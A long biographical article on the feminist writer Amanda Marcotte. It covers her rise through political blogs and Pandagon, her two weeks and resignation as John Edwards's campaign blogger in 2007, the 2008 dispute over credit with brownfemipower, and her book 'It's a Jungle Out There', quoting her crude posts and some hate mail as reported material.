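# Amanda Marcotte: career from feminist blogger to Salon senior politics writer

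## Who is Amanda Marcotte, and how did she become a well-known blogger?

Amanda Marcotte (born 1977) is an American writer on feminism and politics. She became well known in the mid-2000s at Pandagon, a liberal group blog that she joined in 2005 and soon ran. In early 2007 she spent about two weeks running the official blog of John Edwards's presidential campaign, with the title "blogmaster". After that she wrote full time and published three books: *It's a Jungle Out There* (2008), *Get Opinionated* (2010) and *Troll Nation* (2018). She joined the online magazine Salon in 2015 and was its senior politics writer when it ceased publication on November 5, 2026.

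Marcotte grew up in Alpine, a small town in west Texas, and graduated summa cum laude in English literature from St. Edward's University in Austin. The biography on her publisher's site, Hachette Book Group's *Amanda Marcotte*, skips from her degree to the John Edwards campaign, omitting the years when she built a readership while working full-time outside writing. In *Why I had to quit the John Edwards campaign*, Marcotte (2007) described blogging as "essentially my hobby" until the campaign called, and she did not give notice at her day job until then.

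### How political blogs worked

A political blog of that period was a web page where one person or a small group posted short entries, newest first. An entry usually linked to the news story or rival blog it was responding to, and readers argued in the comments. In *Ch-ch-changes* (2015), her farewell to Pandagon at Raw Story, Marcotte recalled early blogging as conversational and homemade. She wrote that most blogs looked terrible and nobody made any money. Bloggers "fisked" one another by quoting an opponent at length and inserting rebuttals. The Iraq War motivated both sides, with liberals angry about it and conservatives defending it. On Fridays, liberal bloggers posted cat pictures or the first ten songs that came up on shuffle.

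Starting a blog cost little or nothing. Marcotte's first was on Blogspot, a free service. As late as January 2009, Soapblox, a hosting service popular with local liberal blogs, cost $15 a month, according to a Pandagon post preserved in Raw Story's *Joe The Reporter*. It was cheap because one man ran it. Hackers had just taken it down, along with many of the blogs that depended on it.

Finding readers was harder than starting a blog, and a newcomer with no newspaper behind her depended mostly on links from bigger sites. Adamic and Glance (2005) studied links between political blogs in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election: Divided They Blog*. Using posts from 40 leading blogs in the two months before the election, they counted how often the blogs referred to one another and measured how much liberals and conservatives wrote about the same topics.

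A group blog offered another way in, since a new writer inherited an existing audience. It could also be a kind of apprenticeship. Ezra Klein, later a New York Times columnist, wrote for three group blogs, the last of them Pandagon, before starting his own. In a farewell quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pandagon Bucks the Trend*, Klein said all three had improved his writing.

Campaigns and newspapers noticed blogs because the audience for politics online was growing fast. Pew survey figures reprinted in O'Reilly's *Political Blogs* show that 75 million Americans, 37 percent of adults, used the internet in 2004 for political news, discussion or campaign activity. The share of Americans getting political news online had risen from 18 percent in 2000 to 29 percent. Blogs drew only part of that audience, but a good one could reach a respectable number of people for almost no money. During the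 2004 campaign, Pandagon, which Klein then wrote with Jesse Taylor, had around 25,000 hits a day, according to LAist's *A Conversation With Political Blogger Ezra Klein of Pandagon*. Hits tend to overstate readership, since one reader can account for several.

That July the Democratic National Committee gave convention credentials to about 35 bloggers, the first time it had done so. The Los Angeles Times' *A nod to blogs* described Klein, 20, and Taylor, 21, typing in the rafters of the Boston arena. Magazines were taking up blogs too. The Washington Monthly took in Kevin Drum's blog, Calpundit, and made it the front page of its website, which brought thousands of new visitors. Poynter's *Blogger Moving Up Front* predicted a market for trading bloggers, with agents.

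Just as the press was deciding to take bloggers seriously, the journalist Garance Franke-Ruta warned that many of them were partisan operatives who used anonymity to stir up angry e-mail campaigns and spread falsehoods. The Columbia Journalism Review excerpted her article.

Left-leaning blogs and their readers were known as the liberal blogosphere, or netroots, and their ties to the Democratic Party tightened quickly. A commentator for Pew Research Center (2006) traced those ties to the "Deaniacs", the bloggers who backed Howard Dean for the 2004 nomination, and asked whether bloggers who had started as watchdogs were becoming appendages of campaigns. The following summer, Mother Jones' *Meet the New Bosses* (2007) described the top liberal bloggers as an elite in their own right, with campaign jobs and lucrative consulting work.

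### What feminist blogs added

Most of that elite was male. Marcotte recalled that in her first years online, a male blogger would ask why women didn't blog and suggest that they weren't tough enough for it. Women who blogged would reply furiously that he had never looked for them, and about three months later another man would write the same post. One round began in February 2005 with a post by Drum at the Washington Monthly. Readers' assumptions were also part of the problem. Marcotte recalled that everyone had assumed "Digby", a woman who wrote under a pseudonym and was one of the most admired liberal writers, was a man.

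Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, the largest liberal community blog, thought it was absurd to complain about white and male dominance in a medium open to all. The Jackson Free Press quoted his advice: "Create a blog. If there's an audience, great." Marcotte's career only partly supports his view. She started a blog from nothing and found readers, but her large audience came when a man who already had one invited her to join him.

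Feminist blogs had meanwhile developed alongside the big political sites. Feministe started in 2001, and Jessica Valenti founded Feministing in 2004; Marcotte once filled in there for a week while Valenti was on vacation. Their writers treated contraception, abortion, sexual violence and popular culture as major political issues. They often argued from personal experience, in a joking, informal voice that appealed to young women. The blogs also helped women who wrote about politics meet one another. Through blogging, Marcotte met Lindsay Beyerstein, who wrote the blog Majikthise and stayed with her in Austin to cover the hearings of Tom DeLay, the Texas Republican leader in Congress.

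### From Mouse Words to Pandagon

Marcotte started Mouse Words, a one-woman blog, in 2004. It won the 2004 Koufax Award for Best New Blog, announced in February 2005. The Koufax Awards were prizes for left-of-center bloggers, named after the left-handed baseball pitcher Sandy Koufax. The physicist Carroll (2005) explained in *Bloggy B. Blog McBlog* that liberals wanted their own prizes because conservative blogs had at first won everything in the general contests.

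The blog Wampum ran the awards, though some accounts of her career mistakenly credit the Washington Monthly, probably because Drum posted about the awards on the magazine's site. Dwight Meredith had founded them at his own blog, and when it closed in 2003 they moved with him to Wampum, as one of Wampum's editors explained in a November post at Daily Kos (2005). Other sources from the time agree. Barlow (2003), in *Everyone must have prizes*, thanked Meredith and a Wampum colleague for organizing that year's round, and the historian Cole (2005), in *Koufax Complete List*, copied the 2004 winners, including "Mouse Words by Amanda Marcotte," from Wampum's page.

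The prize measured popularity among people who read a lot of liberal blogs. Anyone could nominate anyone, and more than 1,000 blogs, bloggers and commenters were in the running for 2004. Readers voted in two rounds, by e-mail or in Wampum's comment threads, and the editors counted the votes by hand. They caught multiple voting that would otherwise have changed the result in two categories. Marcotte finished ahead of Michael Bérubé, a literature professor who conceded in cheerfully crude terms, and James Wolcott, a columnist at Vanity Fair.

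The Wampum editor cited Marcotte as proof that a Koufax award could make a career, since Taylor "tapped" her for Pandagon after she won. The editor was asking for money to pay for the next awards, and so had reason to stress the connection. Taylor did invite her in the same year as the announcement. Marcotte says she joined Pandagon in 2005, which is better evidence than the "around 2004" given in some summaries of her career.

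Taylor had run Pandagon since his college days, including more than a year with Klein. Taylor also left soon after Marcotte joined. According to his 2008 Raw Story biography, he began working for Ted Strickland, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, in October 2005. Klein told readers of The American Prospect that Taylor had been "the soul of Pandagon" and was leaving it to Marcotte and a second blogger, who signed as JEdmunds. That November, Wampum's editor wrote that Marcotte "now runs the joint". Marcotte later said it took her three years to go from a small blog to running Pandagon, but the dates show it took less than two.

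### Her subjects and manner

Most of what Marcotte wrote before 2007 is hard to find in its original form. She wrote that changes of server and software at Pandagon scrambled the archive, deleting months and even years of posts and crediting others to the wrong author. The surviving passages are mostly ones that other people quoted or argued with at the time.

On February 24, 2005, the day after the Koufax results, Susan Stranahan quoted Marcotte's victory post in CJR's *We'll See You in Hell, Bidisha Banerjee!* (2005), which helped preserve it. Marcotte joked that she never typed her entries but dictated them, martini in hand, in a feather-collared robe, to a shirtless cabana boy who was surprisingly muscular for someone at a computer all day. Though a throwaway, the joke shows her method. She took a stock image of feminine glamour and idleness, put herself in it, and reversed the usual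 roles by making the woman the boss and the man the attractive assistant.

There is less evidence of her policy writing. On April 1, 2005, readers commenting on Crooked Timber's *A Personal Stake in the Issue* (2005) were debating whether pharmacists could refuse to fill prescriptions for birth control. One reader recommended Pandagon and Majikthise for "extensive discussions (with links)", having learned that some pharmacists would not even hand the prescription back so that the woman could try elsewhere. The reader did not name the author of the Pandagon posts, and Taylor was still writing there. But Marcotte often wrote about contraception, and the comment shows that readers used the site to follow the issue.

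Marcotte quarreled with allies as well as conservatives. Electrostani's *"Blogger Authenticity" vs. Presidential Campaigning* sided with her in February 2007 but said she had been in the wrong in an earlier dispute among bloggers about the burqa.

The best-known description of her style appeared that same month in Time magazine, in Massimo Calabresi's article about bloggers hired by presidential campaigns. Calabresi called her an outspoken voice of the left and her blogging "provocative and profanity-laced". He also found "a welcome wonkishness" in her work because, unlike some star bloggers, she was willing to go through the details of policy with her readers. *Is there room for extreme bloggers?*, a syndicated column in The Vindicator, quoted another line from Time, which described her style as "issues-based but not above snark and a healthy dose of profanity". The columnist saw the swearing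 as part of a medium where a vivid vocabulary and an over-the-top persona attracted readers, but campaigns wanted those readers without the profanity.

The Austin Chronicle, Marcotte's hometown alternative weekly, interviewed her in February 2007. It credited Pandagon's popularity to her "fearless, uncensored voice" and noted that she was a feminist and an atheist in a field dominated by men. Marcotte said she felt like one of the khaki-clad partisan nerds who made up the rest of the field. She rejected the word "angry", which she considered a sexist way of dismissing women who complain about injustice. Her objection is partly fair, though she herself said in 2015 that grief and rage had driven daily blogging on the left in the Bush years.

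### What became of Pandagon

When Marcotte took the Edwards job, she invited other bloggers to help keep Pandagon going, and it remained a group blog after she came back. Taylor also returned, and the biography at Raw Story lists him as Pandagon's founder and editor after his time in the Ohio governor's office. In January 2009, the blog published a long argument that late-night buses reduce drunk driving, a mock campaign appeal on behalf of pandas, ridicule of a conservative's list of George W. Bush's ten greatest achievements, and several posts on anti-gay pressure groups.

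Judging by the posts around the announcement, Pandagon moved to Raw Story, a liberal news site, in 2012. Marcotte told readers in Raw Story's *Pandagon* that she and Taylor had been doing everything themselves for years and that little would change apart from the company. Raw Story hosted Pandagon and continued after the blog ended, though some accounts mistakenly call it Pandagon's successor.

Marcotte closed the blog in September 2015, when Salon hired her to write about politics full time. Taylor was by then a lawyer. Marcotte wrote that she had been finding it increasingly hard to keep up and that blogging had changed. Some of the old bloggers now ran professional news sites, others had gone into activism or electoral politics, and a few, including Digby, were still doing what they had always done. She gave liberal bloggers part of the credit for a more liberal Democratic Party and for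 the end of the Iraq War, though she acknowledged that many other things had contributed. Raw Story continued to republish her Salon work.

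## Why did she leave John Edwards's campaign within two weeks?

Marcotte announced on January 30, 2007 that she was joining the presidential campaign of John Edwards, who had represented North Carolina in the Senate and had been John Kerry's running mate in 2004. She resigned on February 12. In those thirteen days, conservative bloggers searched her old posts, a Catholic pressure group demanded her dismissal, and the campaign apparently fired her and rehired her within a day. She then published a film review on Pandagon that restarted the dispute.

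### The job Lindsay Beyerstein refused

The campaign had some warning. On January 12, a staff member e-mailed Lindsay Beyerstein of the blog Majikthise to ask whether she might blog for Edwards. He made his pitch two days later in a New York restaurant. Beyerstein recounted the conversation in Salon's *Why I refused to blog for Edwards* (2007).

Beyerstein told him that she was an outspoken atheist who had publicly said that abortion was good and that all drugs, including heroin, should be legal. He answered, "That's you, that's not John Edwards," and promised that she could keep her own blog. Beyerstein thought a staff full of private bloggers would probably end in disaster, because opponents could use anything she posted against the candidate and her readers would wonder whether she still wrote what she thought.

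The staffer then asked about other feminist bloggers, and Marcotte's name came up. Beyerstein called her the best writer among them but warned that she had "real enemies". One had phoned a radio program while Marcotte was on it to announce where he believed she worked. Another had called her employer and tried to get her fired. Beyerstein also expected conservative bloggers to go after whoever took the job. They called this "scalping", which meant harassing a target and the target's employer until one of them gave way. Beyerstein's essay appeared two weeks after the resignations, when it was easy to claim to have predicted the trouble. But she also wrote that news of the hire had left her overjoyed and very surprised.

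Marcotte wrote in a Salon essay that she accepted the campaign job "after not very much time weighing my options", confident that reasonable people could tell a personal post from a campaign one. Melissa McEwan, who wrote the feminist blog Shakespeare's Sister, joined part time. The press generally called McEwan a campaign blogger too, though she described herself as a technical adviser, according to CBS News' *Edwards' Blog Saga, Vol. II*.

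### The Duke lacrosse post

The first trouble came from a criminal case in Edwards's home state. According to Duke University, members of its men's lacrosse team hired two dancers for a party in March 2006, and allegations by one of them led to charges of rape, kidnapping and sexual offense against three students. Prosecutors dropped the rape charges that December after a critical change in her story. On April 11, 2007, the state's attorney general, Roy Cooper, dropped the remaining charges and said the players were innocent, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2007).

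Marcotte wrote about the case on January 21, when the remaining charges still stood but the prosecution was visibly in trouble. *A.G.'s Statement Dropping Duke Rape Case* gives January 13 as the date Attorney General Cooper's office took over from the Durham district attorney. Stuck in the Atlanta airport with CNN playing, Marcotte mocked the network's sympathy for players who, she wrote, had "held someone down and fucked her against her will". She asked, "Can't a few white boys sexually assault a black woman anymore" without people getting upset? Cooper later found "no credible evidence" for the assault she had stated as fact.

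She replaced the post after hostile readers discovered it. Reason's *The Campaign to Sham America* preserved both versions. In the new text, she said she was deleting "this quick shot of a post" because people were exploiting it. Her "official stance" was that the prosecution had "fumbled the ball" and that the prosecutor had been too eager to make a name for himself. In Overlawyered's *Marcotte encore* (2007), a legal blogger correctly pointed out that this took nothing back, since a person could blame the prosecutor's haste and still think the players guilty. Marcotte later said she had rewritten the post to mock her attackers in childish language, but the replacement reads more like a press statement than a joke.

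Some conservatives went further and accused her of purging Pandagon's archives to protect the campaign. That was false, since old server problems had caused the gaps. Michelle Malkin, a conservative columnist and blogger, corrected her version of the charge. Salon's *Edwards campaign fires bloggers* (2007) reported that she then called the truth "even worse for the Edwards campaign", because it had hired Marcotte while such posts were public.

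Critics of the Duke post had more specific complaints. KC Johnson, a historian who blogged about the case, quoted several of Marcotte's posts on it and suggested that Edwards ask for her resignation. A friend of Marcotte's who blogged alongside Johnson defended her in History News Network's *John Edwards and Amanda Marcotte* (2007), arguing that bloggers had every right to revise their posts. In a letter to Talking Points Memo's *Editors’ Blog* (2007), a criminal defense lawyer pointed out the awkward fact that Edwards's former law partner was representing one of the players. Still, the argument stayed mostly on blogs for the first week.

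### The posts about Catholicism

On February 6, Bill Donohue, president of the Catholic League, demanded that Edwards fire both women, whom he called "anti-Catholic vulgar trash-talking bigots". The Catholic League's *Huge Victory Scored; Edwards’ Bigots Resign* lists the posts he objected to.

In the most recent post, from December 26, 2006, Marcotte accused the church of caring less about girls than about getting the state "to force women to bear more tithing Catholics". In October she had written that the pope had to tell the mothers of stillborn babies that their children were "cast into Satan's maw". In the oldest of her posts on the list, from June 14, she jokingly asked what would have happened if Mary had taken Plan B, the emergency contraceptive, "after the Lord filled her with his hot, white, sticky Holy Spirit". Her answer was "You'd have to justify your misogyny with another ancient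 mythology."

Marcotte defended the joke as a parody of the hypothetical questions that opponents of abortion like to pose. She also said that Donohue had left out what prompted it, her discovery that marriage classes at some Catholic churches were handing out false information about contraception. That explains her anger, but it doesn't make the joke a comment on policy, because the humor depends entirely on describing the virgin birth as a sex act. The line about "tithing Catholics" is closer to a political argument, since it concerns what the church wanted the law to do, but another Talking Points Memo correspondent heard in it the 19th-century prejudice that the church was a racket living off superstitious followers.

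The case against McEwan was much weaker. She had referred to George W. Bush's "wingnut Christofascist base", told religious conservatives in obscene terms to keep out of other people's beds, and written that the pope and other Christian leaders spoke out against "gay tolerance". A writer at Commonweal, a liberal Catholic magazine, found nothing anti-Catholic in these remarks. Fox News' *Charges of Bigotry Fly in John Edwards Blogger Flap* reported that McEwan mentioned her vote for John Kerry, a Catholic, and her degree from Loyola University.

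Marcotte said that an Associated Press reporter e-mailed her the press release with Donohue's complaint at 4:30 that afternoon and had finished the story an hour later. The complaint was in The New York Times the next morning.

### Did the campaign fire them?

On Wednesday, February 7, Salon reported that Edwards had dismissed both women. Campaign spokeswoman Jennifer Palmieri said she would "caution" the magazine against reporting this and promised a statement later. Liberal bloggers were furious. Chris Bowers of the blog MyDD wrote that he would never support Edwards if the two lost their jobs and would become "a staunch Edwards supporter" if they kept them.

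The campaign released its statement on Thursday, and Salon's *Statement of the Edwards campaign* (2007) printed it in full. Edwards said that the tone of some of the posts had "personally offended" him and that he would not permit "that kind of intolerant language" from his staff, even as satire. But he said he believed in giving everyone "a fair shake", and he accepted the women's assurance that they had never meant to malign anyone's faith. He did not mention the reported firing.

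Later that day, Salon's *Edwards campaign rehires bloggers Marcotte and McEwen* (2007) gave a fuller account from people inside and close to the campaign. These sources said the campaign had fired both women on Wednesday morning and then spent the day in heated conference calls about whether to reverse the decision. That night Edwards telephoned the two and asked them to come back. Palmieri denied that the campaign had fired anyone. When Salon asked whether the women had ever had the impression that they were out, she said only that discussions had gone on for about 36 hours and that Edwards, who had never met either of them, wanted to give them time to decide how to respond. Another spokeswoman, Kate Bedingfield, said in the National Catholic Register's *Edwards Embraces Bloggers* that the two "were never fired."

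Salon's version is more likely. Its sources were anonymous, but they described the events in some detail, while Palmieri avoided the main question. The liberal blogger Steve Gilliard also said he had heard of the firing from several sources of his own, and that many people had kept quiet during the negotiations. Salon's editor, Joan Walsh, quoted him in the magazine's *Fighting words* (2007). Gilliard was not an ally of Salon, and he denounced it a few days later over its coverage of Barack Obama. The campaign's denial could be technically true if someone told the women they were fired and Edwards changed his mind before anyone made it official.

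Neither woman clarified the matter at the time. Writing in Salon, Marcotte said she could not comment on the magazine's story. In Salon's *Transparency and the Edwards campaign* (2007), Scott Rosenberg found it strange that the public was learning about the two women from unnamed insiders when both had blogs.

### The film review and the resignations

In the Catholic League's *John Edwards Tolerates Anti-Catholicism*, Donohue responded to Edwards's decision by promising a "nationwide public relations blitz" that would run through 2007. Another Catholic group, Catholics in Alliance for the Common Good, had objected to "religiously intolerant remarks" but said it accepted Edwards's assurances.

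Then Marcotte reviewed *Children of Men*, a film set in a future where women can no longer have children. She liked its nonsexist treatment of the virgin birth. She wrote that the Christian version was "generally interpreted as super-patriarchal", with a god "so powerful he can impregnate without befouling himself by touching a woman". An Associated Press report carried in CBS News' *Edwards Campaign Blogger Quits* dates the review to Monday, February 12, but Marcotte's essay gives "Saturday, Feb. 11", though the 11th was a Sunday. The Catholic League's count of three days after Edwards's statement also points to the 11th.

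The review interpreted the story without obscenity and was far milder than the joke about Plan B. It was damaging because it came just after Edwards had told the country that such language would stop. ABC News' *Edwards' Campaign Blogger Quits Amid Controversy* (2007) reported that he had also spoken to Marcotte about the language and that the review surprised his staff. Donohue issued a new press release on Monday. Brian O'Dwyer, a New York lawyer who led the Democratic Party's council for white ethnic voters, called the post "morally wrong" and, for Edwards, "politically stupid", in a statement that National Review reproduced.

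Marcotte resigned that night. She wrote on Pandagon that "every time I coughed, I was risking the Edwards campaign". The Catholic League described her departure as forced, and others wondered whether the campaign had pushed her. She denied this in a comment quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Swift-blogging* (2007): "I offered my resignation and it was accepted." ABC's report that she quit before the campaign could react supports her account. In an e-mail interview for The Austin Chronicle's *Lost in Cyberspace*, she said she had realized that Donohue would keep going until she had no choice, "so better to just get it over with".

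McEwan left the next day, February 13. According to Fox News, Bedingfield told reporters "that was her decision". McEwan refused to let Donohue or the conservative bloggers take credit. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Second blogger resigns from Edwards campaign* (2007) quotes her blaming individuals who used the public criticism as an excuse to flood her blog and inbox with "vitriol and veiled threats".

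### A smear, hostility to women, or her own words?

Marcotte blamed a "right-wing smear machine". She said volunteer bloggers attacked a target until professionals such as Donohue noticed and took the attacks to newspapers and cable news. Events roughly followed that course, as the bloggers had tried for a week to interest the national press before Donohue succeeded in an afternoon. In *CNN, MSNBC aired Donohue's criticism of Edwards bloggers without noting his bigotry* (2007), Media Matters complained that television repeated his charges but left out his own record, including his claim that "secular Jews who hate Christianity" controlled Hollywood.

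But a smear usually involves a falsehood, and apart from the story about the archives, her critics mostly had her words right. Jim Geraghty of National Review mocked "smear campaigns" that consisted of "quoting someone accurately". Some of her critics were also far from conservative. O'Dwyer was a Democrat, and Commonweal criticized Donohue as harshly as it did Marcotte. "Smear" better describes McEwan's treatment, since Donohue grouped her with Marcotte, who had written much harsher things.

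Marcotte also believed that sexism drove the campaign against her. In her resignation post, she wrote that Donohue and his allies could not accept that a campaign would hire "a mere woman like me" for her skills. James Joyner replied in Outside the Beltway's *Amanda Marcotte Resigns from Edwards Campaign* that her sex was irrelevant. He pointed out that women had held far more senior posts, with Susan Estrich running Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign in 1988 and Donna Brazile running Al Gore's in 2000. He suspected that Marcotte would have objected if Bush had hired an equally combative conservative blogger.

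Joyner was probably right about Donohue's complaint, which would have made sense against a man who had written the same joke, but his examples have little bearing on the abuse. Marcotte said most of her hate mail came from men and almost all of it mentioned her sex. The Women's Media Center's *Feminist Bloggergate* reproduced some of the comments sent to the two blogs, including one from a reader who thought a couple of years of daily rape in Iraq would teach the recipient to appreciate America. On February 5, the day before Donohue said anything, Marcotte's friend at History News Network had described misogynist attacks on her appearance and private life. McEwan said she quit because of such harassment.

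When liberal bloggers heard of the firings, some criticized Patrick Hynes, a blogger and consultant to John McCain who had written a book defending the religious right. He called the criticism fair play and relatively mild, and McCain's staff shrugged it off. But Hynes had not joked about the virgin birth, so his easier treatment cannot show how much of Marcotte's trouble came from being a woman.

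Her critics had the stronger argument about her apology. In her February 8 statement, she said that her writings on religion were "generally satirical" and criticized only public policy, and added, "I am sorry if anyone was personally offended". Grant Gallicho of Commonweal observed that being sorry "if" is different from being sorry "that". The Los Angeles Times' *Jesus Christ, can’t you just admit you like making fun of Jesus* (2007) called her statement "a lie", because the joke was plainly meant to offend believers, but added that she didn't need to apologize for it. Marcotte more or less agreed with them once she was free to speak. On the night she resigned, she told Pandagon's readers that she had "never apologized for my opinions or beliefs" and that people who took her writing out of context were at fault for any hurt.

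Donohue's attacks and the threats made the job miserable, but Edwards had already decided to put up with Donohue. Marcotte's review took away Edwards's defense. She called the review a "naïve mistake" in an interview with Ari Melber for The Nation, in a column that CBS News reprinted. In *Blogging As A Weapon*, Melber thought the quarrel could have ended on February 8 if she had stopped writing about religion and Donohue had stopped attacking.

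### What commentators concluded about campaign bloggers

Many blamed Edwards for failing to prepare. Talking Points Memo was surprised that a campaign could hire such writers without planning for somebody reading their archives. Walsh saw no good outcome in any case, because Marcotte would either tone herself down and lose the readers Edwards wanted, or keep offending other people and leave him to spend the campaign defending her.

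John Dickerson of Slate, quoted in The Week's *Edwards*, thought every campaign wanted both the energy of blogs and complete control of its message, a combination he called "a ready-made car wreck". The columnist Froma Harrop wanted candidates to visit blogs as guests and leave the hosting to others. In *Edwards Gets Blogged Down*, Harrop (2007) also thought Edwards should have fired both women. A former aide to Senator Joe Lieberman urged Democrats to deny bloggers access as well as jobs. Melber considered that a trap, because the netroots brought in money and volunteers that Republicans would be glad to see Democrats lose.

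The syndicated columnist in The Vindicator worried about who would be left if only the most cautious bloggers could move into politics. Marcotte had the same worry about feminists in particular. One young blogger wrote that, after watching the controversy, she would never work on a political campaign.

Walsh was more troubled by what the affair had done to bloggers' independence. Most liberal bloggers had insisted that nobody had fired the two women, and she suspected they cared more about keeping allies inside a campaign than learning what had happened. She noted that journalists who went to work for politicians did not keep their writing jobs.

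Beyerstein advised campaigns to hire disciplined operatives who could cultivate independent bloggers, and to keep "bomb-throwing surrogates" off the payroll so that the candidate would not have to answer for them. Her model was Jim Webb's 2006 Senate race in Virginia. Webb hired two bloggers, but they were party activists who had helped persuade him to run and already agreed with him. His campaign benefited more from bloggers it did not pay. A Webb campaign videographer was filming Webb's opponent, George Allen, when Allen called the videographer "macaca". The staff put the clip on YouTube, e-mailed some supporters and waited. Independent bloggers spread it, the clip drew more than 600,000 views, and Webb avoided the blame for going negative.

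## What did she write between the campaign and Salon?

Marcotte had given notice at her day job to work for Edwards, so her resignation from his campaign in February 2007 left her with neither job. According to her Hachette Book Group biography, she began writing full-time then. Besides her Salon essay, she recounted her two weeks on the campaign in *Austin's Barbarian Blogger* for her hometown weekly, The Austin Chronicle.

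Marcotte still wrote mainly for Pandagon, but she took on other regular work. By April 2008 she was also blogging at the site Offsprung and writing for RH Reality Check, an online publication on reproductive health and rights that later became Rewire. By 2009 she was contributing to Double X, a women's site that grew out of XX Factor, Slate's blog on women, politics and culture. In May 2010 she still had all these jobs except Offsprung, according to Feministing (2010), which also listed a weekly RH Reality Check podcast, Reality Cast. The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times also published her work.

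Small publications had a practical reason to want her, since other bloggers widely linked to and discussed whatever she wrote, as Dean (2011) observed in *Building a Better (Critical Democratic) Speech Culture*, a law thesis on feminist blogs and free speech. She also gave talks on feminism and new media. A speaker biography at the Woodhull Foundation lists the National Organization for Women and Netroots Nation, the liberal bloggers' convention, among her hosts, and describes her as the "briefly infamous" former Edwards blogger.

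### "Can a Person Be Illegal?"

Her best-known article from these years appeared at RH Reality Check on April 2, 2008, and is now available from Rewire News Group as *Can A Person Be Illegal?* It began with a news story about a 22-year-old Colombian immigrant. An immigration agent had used the threat of deportation to rape her, and she had recorded the assault on her cell phone. Marcotte complained that most reports called the assault sex while making clear that he had coerced her.

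Marcotte concluded that immigration was a feminist issue and that the line between "legal" and "illegal" immigrants distracted people from the hostility that all immigrants faced. The Colombian woman had entered on a tourist visa, overstayed it, and then applied for a green card after marrying a citizen. Marcotte compared this to letting her own car's inspection expire and later renewing the sticker, and wrote that nobody had called her very being illegal.

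The rest of the article concerned abortion and domestic violence. A Honduran immigrant faced charges after she took an ulcer drug to end her pregnancy and gave birth to a premature baby who died. A Mexican immigrant in South Carolina went to jail for inducing an abortion at home with the same drug. Marcotte blamed both cases on the cost of legal abortion and immigrants' fear of anyone in authority, including doctors. Citing the Family Violence Prevention Fund, she wrote that abusive husbands threatened to have their wives deported and that immigrant women suffered more domestic violence than women in general. She ended with men who were protesting online against a law that made clients of international marriage brokers disclose any history of domestic violence.

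The evidence supports part of Marcotte's argument. It shows that a woman who can be deported is easier to blackmail, and that the agent and the husbands knew this. Marcotte also blamed the word "illegals", which she said made women targets by dehumanizing them, but none of her examples tests that claim. The inspection sticker example also weakens her argument, because nobody could have used the sticker to force Marcotte into anything, whereas the agent had power over the woman because of her immigration status.

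### The dispute over credit

Within a week, other feminist bloggers were accusing Marcotte of using the work of women of color without credit. They had in mind a blogger who wrote as brownfemipower and had covered violence against immigrant women for years. Brownfemipower had spoken at WAM!, a conference on women and the media in Boston on March 28–30, just before Marcotte's article came out.

On April 8, a blogger named Lisa published a post telling an unnamed person to "stop stealing". The same day, a blogger signing as Sylvia/M reproduced Marcotte's article with every sentence linked to a post by brownfemipower. Sylvia/M wanted readers to see how much earlier work existed, and to ask why Marcotte had written as an authority on the subject without mentioning any of it. The links looked like proof of plagiarism, but Sylvia/M later explained that they did not show word-for-word copying.

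Marcotte replied in the comments on the blog of Hugo Schwyzer, a college teacher who had demanded better evidence from her accusers. She said the idea had come from an American Civil Liberties Union conference on immigration that she attended on March 8, and that an NPR report on the green card case had given her a way to connect it to women's rights. "These are not minor issues that only BFP is paying attention to," she wrote. According to Dean, it eventually became clear that she had not attended brownfemipower's speech.

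This is a good answer to the charge of theft. Feministing's editors also said they did not believe Marcotte was a plagiarist, though they conceded that white feminists had a history of appropriating such ideas. But it does not answer Sylvia/M. well. Commenters noticed that the article had not mentioned the ACLU conference or its speakers either. One critic said that Marcotte was, by her own account, a regular reader of brownfemipower's blog, in which case she at least knew where to send her readers. Marcotte made matters worse by suggesting that people were attacking her because she had "a lot of traffic and a book deal".

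Brownfemipower's own allegation is harder to establish because she took her blog offline on April 9. In a passage quoted in Skepchick's *The F word, Racism, and Skepticism*, she objects to people who get book deals, CNN interviews and campaign jobs "taking my ideas". Her original post did not name Marcotte, but few other bloggers fit the description. On April 16, she wrote that she had never meant to claim ownership of the material. She wanted a movement that shared power with women of color, and she stopped calling herself a feminist because she did not think feminism was one. Marcotte had reason to think people were calling her a thief, but brownfemipower could fairly complain that the argument about theft had drowned out everything else she said.

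Holly, a blogger at Feministe, tried to move the discussion away from Marcotte's guilt. She wrote that some feminist bloggers had "a bigger megaphone than others", for reasons that had little to do with merit, and that white writers who took up immigration should use theirs to help immigrants and women of color be heard. She closed the comments after about a day, when there were 299 and most of the argument was still about Marcotte.

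### *It's a Jungle Out There*

Marcotte's first book, *It's a Jungle Out There: The Feminist Survival Guide to Politically Inhospitable Environments*, came out on March 25, 2008, from Seal Press, a small feminist publisher. It is a 200-page humor book in eight sections. A reader's review, *Who Says Feminists Don't Have A Sense of Humor?* (2008), describes some chapters as advice on spotting and handling certain types of people and others as attacks on stories popular in the media. The reviewer liked the book but doubted it would persuade anyone who wasn't already a feminist.

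In *Survival Guide for Life in a Sexist Society*, an interview with Filipovic (2008), Marcotte said that readers of her blog kept asking how to fight sexism from day to day, and that she took her book's form from *The Zombie Survival Guide*. Seal Press liked its authors to end with a list of resources. Every feminist book she had read listed the same books and blogs, so she recommended music and films.

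Marcotte mainly argued that no woman can opt out of a sexist society by living correctly. "There's no escape hatch, we can only change society," she told Filipovic. She therefore thought feminists should stop defending every personal decision as feminist merely because a woman had chosen it. She wanted women to admit that choices such as getting breast implants were compromises, as she did about her own choices, and to put their effort into politics. But she asked more of women with money and freedom, who she thought had a duty to live in a more feminist way because others would learn from seeing it.

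She also distrusted the word "choice" in arguments about abortion. Men's rights activists had begun to argue that if a woman could choose an abortion, a man could choose not to support his child. Marcotte advised feminists to talk about a right to control one's own body, which men have equally and which doesn't excuse anyone from supporting a child already born.

The chapter on contraception, which AlterNet printed with the interview, is about Quiverfull, a conservative evangelical movement that rejects all birth control, including the rhythm method. Marcotte called Quiverfull the logical conclusion of opposition to abortion and contraception, and tried to show that the movement was close to ordinary conservatism. Her account of its worry about white birth rates came from Kathryn Joyce's reporting in The Nation, and she paired it with a 2006 newspaper column in which Mark Steyn complained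 that the actress Scarlett Johansson was putting off having children. She quoted Justice Anthony Kennedy's 2007 opinion upholding a federal ban on one method of late abortion to illustrate the view that women are mothers above all. She also cited a Boston Globe op-ed on abortion that never used the words "woman", "women" or "pregnant".

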